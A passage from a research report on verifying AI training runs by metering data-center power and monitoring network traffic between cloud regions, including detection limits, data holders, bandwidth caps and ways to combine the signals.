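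The balance detects changes better than constant loads. If a hidden cluster is already running when monitoring starts, the constant term includes its load, and the cluster goes unnoticed until it switches off. Parshall also had to multiply one meter's reading by 0.58 to make the balance work, and did not find out why. No one has yet tried the method for this purpose on an ordinary utility line, which can have more than a thousand customers whose meters report only every 15 minutes or every hour.

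Utilities have used similar methods against electricity theft. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings from customer meters with those from about 9,000 measuring points on its grid to help find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Theft fell by more than 80%, although much of the decline came before the utility began making these comparisons.

A hidden cluster whose electricity is billed through a larger customer's meter does not appear in an energy balance, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. Training a model with 10^26 calculations on 16-chip clusters would take about 131 sites, hidden among roughly 235,000 possible hosts. About 2,650 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming every visit to a site with a cluster detects it. A run ten times smaller would need only 13 sites, and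 because there would be fewer to find, the same chance of detection would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

At a declared cloud campus, an energy balance doesn't show what the accelerators are doing, because their load appears in both the upstream and downstream readings and cancels. If the campus has separate building meters, the balance could still reveal equipment missing from the accounts, because the meters' total would be lower than the reading at the grid connection. Parshall suggests combining grid monitoring with meters inside declared sites to limit how much computing could be hidden there, but leaves this for future work.

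### The sites a verifier already knows

Finding large AI campuses is now much easier than getting their electricity readings. When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 sites in the United States with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of world capacity.

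In late November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power capacity, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. By then, Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Texas had the most listed sites, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each.

A list of 99 sites is short enough to make pooling practical. At one false alarm per day per meter, those sites would produce about 3,000 false alarms a month, compared with six million from the 200,000 lines in Parshall's national screen. Even 3,000 is too many to investigate individually, but analysts could reduce the number by raising the threshold and comparing sites.

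The database also shows that OpenAI uses both Oracle's campus in Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites. If a developer trained one model at two companies' campuses, adding up only one company's readings would miss part of the run. The verifier therefore needs to group sites by who uses the accelerators, not just by who owns the buildings.

Epoch AI estimates the sites' capacity and does not meter their actual use. It puts average power use at 60–80% of capacity, so the 99 sites together draw roughly 12–16 GW. The 300 MW run would account for about 2% of that. A verifier can use the database to decide where to put meters, but the uncertainty about actual use is far larger than the run's power draw.

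### Who holds the readings

No single organization normally holds all the readings. A provider may buy power from several utilities, and regional grid operators hold other measurements. The provider is the most likely to have data from every campus, but a verifier may not want to rely on that data.

| Holder | Readings | Typical time resolution | Main use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing systems | Energy used in each interval | 15 minutes, sometimes 30 minutes or an hour | Comparing average power across sites |
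| Utility control centers | Measurements from substations | Every few seconds | Finding starts and stops; some slow rhythms |
| Transmission companies and grid operators | Phasor measurement units | 30 or 60 readings per second | Comparing rhythms and the timing of steps |
| Provider | Meters for buildings and equipment | Varies; Meta's racks record one-second averages | Separating the run from other work on a campus |

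Fifteen-minute data is good enough for the square-root calculation, and most commercial and industrial customers in the United States already have meters that can collect it. These meters measure voltage and current thousands of times a second but normally keep only the total energy for each interval. Parshall found no American utility that continuously collected readings more than once a second from commercial meters, except in pilot projects. Fast readings are more likely to be available for large campuses, which connect to transmission lines, where fast instruments are more common.

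NERC is pressing for more recorders at large computing sites. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes significant oscillations and sudden load reductions at these sites that leave operators little time to respond. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) urged transmission companies to install recorders there or get access to existing ones. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one during disturbances. A steady training rhythm might not trigger the switch, so a verifier would need to know the resolution of the continuous recording.

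The alert also asks grid planners to collect information on what each facility is used for, including the percentages for AI training and for serving users. It asks them to review a site again if its use changes significantly, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. A verifier could compare these declarations with the power readings. NERC is also working on a registration category for computing sites of at least 20 MW, which would include every campus in the twenty-site example.

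The recommendations are not mandatory, and NERC cannot penalize a company for ignoring them. Under the alert, transmission companies should share the recordings with grid planners, reliability coordinators and NERC to investigate disturbances. The alert does not give outside parties access to the recordings to check AI training, and NERC's rules protect confidential information and details of critical infrastructure. Even the published Bonneville software guide conceals the names of its measurement channels.

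American law may allow more access to a company's readings than to a household's. Parshall notes that searches of commercial customers face less constitutional scrutiny and that administrative warrants are possible. But passing on readings for a new purpose can lead to a lawsuit, as it did when Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use. A verifier would probably need a law, treaty or contract covering each utility and campus, including any abroad.

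The provider could also supply the readings itself. The verifier could check them by averaging the provider's fast data over 15-minute intervals and comparing the results with the utility's billing data. This would reveal missing or altered energy use but not a false rhythm with the correct average, so comparing rhythms would still require a fast meter that the provider doesn't control.

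## Reading the network traffic between regions

Power readings can suggest that several campuses are working on the same job. Network traffic between them could provide more direct evidence, because only campuses training a model together have to exchange updates. How much a verifier can learn from this traffic depends on who measures it and how often the campuses exchange updates.

### Who can observe the traffic

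The cloud provider can see this traffic far better than anyone else. Its switches can copy parts of passing packets to a monitoring server, which records each data flow's start time, duration, size, and sending and receiving machines. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such records on a cloud platform whose customers do not reveal how they have set up their training jobs.

Their method works because GPUs in a training job communicate only with others in the same job. The software links every pair of GPUs that exchanged data within one minute, then groups the linked GPUs. Switches cannot record traffic that stays inside a server, so the software also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 training jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the platform's internal customers. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly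 identified whether each communicating pair was using data or pipeline parallelism.

These results come from inside individual clusters. A provider with similar records from its long-distance links should also be able to tell which campuses are sharing a job. A verifier could ask for those records, but would have to trust the provider not to alter them.

A carrier that leases fiber to the provider learns much less. Microsoft says it invests in private or "dark" fiber for its city, land and undersea routes. With dark fiber, the customer connects its own equipment at both ends, so the carrier knows the route and the number of fibers but does not handle the data. The carrier also can't judge the amount of traffic from the strength of the light, because an optical channel keeps transmitting when it has no data to carry. If the provider rents ready-made capacity instead, the carrier's own equipment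 can count the data passing through.

A treaty or contract could give a verifier its own network tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps at several levels, from individual chips to whole groups of servers. The taps closest to the chips would reveal the most but be very difficult to install.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a tap on every connection between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if the data is altered. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200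 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites that serve models to users, and synchronous training would give it far more data to store. By the earlier calculation, two sites training a 2-trillion-parameter model in five-second steps each send an average of 6.4 terabits per second, or about 69 petabytes a day. But a verifier who only wants to know whether the sites are training together may not need the contents of the traffic, because its volume and timing would be strong evidence.

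The tap could also detect low-communication training. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could send out about 40 megabits per second of undeclared data undetected. Low-communication training of the same model needs about 400 times that rate. But the researchers have not yet built the device, and it would work only if data had no other way out of the site.

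Outsiders can observe only construction, permits and equipment orders, but a large link can involve a substantial amount of each. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16–48 petabits per second between two of the company's regions. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), one fiber pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, so the link would need roughly 310 to 940 pairs. Connecting AI sites at this scale usually requires burying new fiber. Routes longer than 150 km also need amplifier sites, which would be large and require planning permits, though Meta's first AI links were short enough not to need these sites.

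Construction records can therefore help identify which campuses an operator has prepared for synchronous training, but not when a run takes place. They also can't reveal low-communication training, which needs so little bandwidth that it would require no new construction.

### What encryption leaves visible

Meta encrypts the links between its regions with MACsec, which scrambles each packet as it leaves one router and restores it at the next. Someone tapping the fiber could still measure how much data passes, when, and between which routers. But MACsec hides the accelerators' addresses, so an outside observer could not group the accelerators by job as Jiang and colleagues did.

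Timing is only useful if the measurements are frequent enough. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes AI traffic as arriving in synchronized bursts that last milliseconds. Conventional monitoring every 30 seconds usually misses these bursts, so Google also measures at intervals of less than a millisecond. The 30-second records would still show the average rate, which may be enough to detect when a synchronous run starts and stops.

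### Training traffic beside ordinary traffic

The most useful published figures on ordinary traffic between data centers are for Effingo, Google's internal copying service. Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day?* (2024) reports that it moves an average of 1.2 exabytes a day, or 111 terabits per second. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* quotes Gary Illyes of Google giving almost the same rate.

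If Google's 43 cloud regions shared that company-wide total equally, each would send about 2.6 terabits per second. The figure is probably out of date, because traffic on Google's long-distance network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. If copying has grown at that pace, each region's share would now be around 8 terabits per second. A synchronous run at 6.4 terabits per second would add about 80% to the traffic from a typical region, while low-communication training, at 16 gigabits per second, would add about 0.2%.

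| Traffic or capacity | Terabits per second |
|---|---|
| Low-communication training, 2 trillion parameters, one exchange every 100 steps | 0.016 |
| Synchronous training, 2 trillion parameters | 6.4 |
| Google's copying service, worldwide average in 2024 | 111 |
| Microsoft's AI network, capacity | 400 |
| Microsoft's entire long-distance network, capacity | 18,000 |
| Meta's link between two regions, capacity | 16,000–48,000 |

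The figure for Microsoft's entire network comes from the company's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability*, which also gives a figure of "more than 4 petabits per second" without explaining the difference.

Meta's link could carry thousands of times what the example run needs on average, probably because Meta sizes its links for what the GPUs could send at full speed. At 400 gigabits per second each, 100,000 GPUs could send 40 petabits per second. Meta typically provides about 1/4.5 of that between a building's network and the layer that connects buildings, or roughly 9 petabits per second. A link this large could look almost empty during a frontier run, so a verifier should measure the amount of data rather than the percentage of capacity in use.

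Most of a training run's communication never crosses a link between regions. In Meta's training on more than 100,000 GPUs, Li and colleagues found that only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

### Patterns to expect, and traffic that resembles them

A synchronous run between two sites should produce bursts of about equal size in both directions. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, each burst should be 32 terabits, repeated every five seconds. The bursts will be longer and less distinct if the operator sends gradients while the accelerators are still computing. In both cases, the pattern should repeat at every training step for weeks or months.

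*Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (Shokarev, 2025) also describes training traffic as bursty and usually limited to a few flows. Shokarev tested the exchange between four GPUs over a 50 km spool of fiber, at up to 800 gigabits per second in each direction. The GPUs repeated the exchange without training a model, so the test is weak evidence about the timing of a real run.

The size of each burst could reveal the size of the model. A 32-terabit burst at 16 bits per parameter would correspond to 2 trillion parameters. To rely on this estimate, a verifier would need to know how the operator compresses gradients and whether other links carry part of the exchange. The number of parameters doesn't determine how much computation training takes, but power readings could provide a separate estimate of that.

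Several other kinds of traffic share some of these features:

| Traffic between two sites | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | About equal both ways | Every step, for weeks or months |
| Low-communication training | About equal both ways | Every few minutes, or a small steady flow, for weeks or months |
| Reinforcement learning with a separate training site | Mostly away from the training site | With each new version of the model |
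| Copying a dataset | One way | Minutes to days, then stops |
| Saving checkpoints at another site | One way | Regular, for as long as the run lasts |
| Sending out a finished model | One way, to many sites | When the developer releases or updates it |
| Backups and database copies | One way or both | Continuous or on a schedule, often for years |

Effingo carries many of these copies. Illyes mentions search indexes, ranking signals and people's photos, and Nawrot and Morton (2023) explain in *Effingo* that the service also moves data for Google's cloud customers. AI adds more copying, and Converge Digest reports that Meta has improved its data caching to manage a surge in AI traffic on its long-distance network.

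Copies of text datasets are easy to distinguish from synchronous training because they finish quickly. At 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bytes per token, the training text for a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 160 terabytes. Copying it at 6.4 terabits per second would take less than four minutes. Copying video takes much longer, but the traffic still flows mainly in one direction.

Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from which a run can restart, are a bigger problem for detecting low-communication training. For a model of this size, a checkpoint with the optimizer's data occupies about 24 terabytes. If an operator trained the model at one campus and sent a checkpoint to another campus every hour, the traffic would average 53 gigabits per second, more than three times the traffic of low-communication training between the two campuses. The direction of the traffic would help distinguish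 checkpoint transfers from low-communication training, but only if the verifier could separate that traffic from everything else on the link.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify from traffic alone, because a site that receives new versions of a model may be either generating attempts for training or answering users' questions.

### Experiments with encrypted traffic

Researchers have identified AI work from encrypted traffic in several experiments, but none covered links between cloud regions. The closest ones involved federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange only updates. Federated learning resembles low-communication training on a very small scale.

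*FLARE* (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic during federated training and divided it into windows of about five minutes. It used packet and flow statistics to distinguish convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, from recurrent networks, a design for sequences such as text. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) also studies how to recognize a model's design from network traffic. *FLINT* (2026) used 5G radio signals, without access to individual packets, and found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to tell modern families of models apart.

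That negative result matters less to a verifier, who needs to know only whether two campuses are training a model together, not how the model is designed. But a cloud backbone carries far more unrelated traffic than the networks in these experiments.

Serving a model also produces recognizable traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) trains a classifier to infer from encrypted traffic which language model a user is contacting and what category of question the user asked. But the researchers assume that every exchange belongs to a known list of models and categories. A verifier watching a backbone has no such list, so success in these tests would not guarantee success there.

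### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center's accelerators into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod could still answer users' questions, because text requires very little data, but it could not exchange gradients efficiently. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm that the limiting equipment was in place, without access to the operator's code or models. Scher and Thiergart expect this could be ready in less than two years.

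They calculate an example cap for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters:

| Use of a 128-GPU pod | Data rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 131,000 megabytes per second |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Answering text questions | At most about 0.085 megabytes per second |
| Suggested cap | 0.125 megabytes per second (1 megabit per second) |

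The figure for low-communication training assumes that pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. This reduces the ratio of training traffic to serving traffic from about 1.5 million to about 150. The suggested cap would still make such a run roughly 100 times slower. But every further reduction in training traffic would narrow the gap, and the verifier could not lower the cap much in response, because serving could already need two thirds of the capped bandwidth.

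Dividing the model's layers between pods would not get around the cap in their example. A run with 128 pods could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if it compressed the intermediate results 100-fold. The actual Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

The cap also has drawbacks. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might need a higher limit and closer supervision. Generating text for another model to learn from is a growing part of training, and the cap would not stop pods from doing it.

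A cap on the links between campuses would be much weaker than one between pods. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a campus with 100,000 GPUs would need only about 0.5 gigabits per second to answer text questions, and low-communication training of a 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 30 times as much. The gap is far smaller than the factor of 150 for a pod because all the pods on a campus can share one exchange. A real campus also needs much more bandwidth than this for copies and backups, so a cap strict enough to prevent low-communication training would interfere with ordinary cloud services.

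### Conspicuous traffic or lost efficiency

Low-communication training leaves much less traffic than synchronous training but wastes some of the computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a formula for the part of this loss that comes from exchanging less often:

share of computation kept = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

H is the number of steps between exchanges, and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. The run keeps 95% of the value of its computation with an exchange every 10 steps and 90% with one every 100 steps. Each further tenfold reduction in exchanges lowers the figure by another five percentage points. The formula is an extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, and it doesn't include the additional loss from dividing the run among more sites.

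Making up for the lost computation should use extra electricity, which meters would record. To make up for a 10% loss, a 100-day, 300 MW run would have to draw about 333 MW or continue for another 11 days. Reducing the traffic therefore makes a run slightly easier to detect from its power use, although an extra 33 MW spread over several campuses would be hard to notice.

Low traffic between two campuses is strong evidence against synchronous training of a large model across them, but not against low-communication training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that traffic monitoring and bandwidth caps would probably be ineffective against a determined developer. But that paper is mainly about small, undeclared sites, and someone verifying a large cloud provider at least knows which campuses to examine and where the links between them end.

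### Matching traffic to power

Combining traffic and power readings could provide stronger evidence than either alone, though nobody appears to have tested this. In a synchronous run, bursts of traffic between the sites should coincide with dips in power at both. Either signal alone could have another cause, but if the bursts and both sites' dips sped up and slowed down together, a shared training run would be by far the most likely explanation.

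If the accelerators keep computing while data travels between the sites, the dips in power may come from exchanges inside each site and occur slightly before or after the bursts of traffic between them. A constant delay would not matter, because both rhythms would still change together. Dummy calculations like Meta's could remove the dips, but the bursts would remain.

Interruptions might be easier to match because they last for minutes, so detecting them doesn't require fast instruments. If a failure stopped a whole synchronous run, traffic between the sites would stop and their power draw would fall at the same time.

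Traffic could also help a verifier recognize false alarms caused by the grid. If traffic continues while a site's metered load suddenly falls, the site has probably switched to backup power and its computers are still running.

This approach is less useful for low-communication training. Sites that pause to exchange updates would show a burst of traffic and a dip in power at the same time. Sites that send the model in fragments while they keep computing would show only a small, steady flow of traffic and no matching dip. A large cloud provider already has both traffic and power records, so it could test the method on one of its own training runs.
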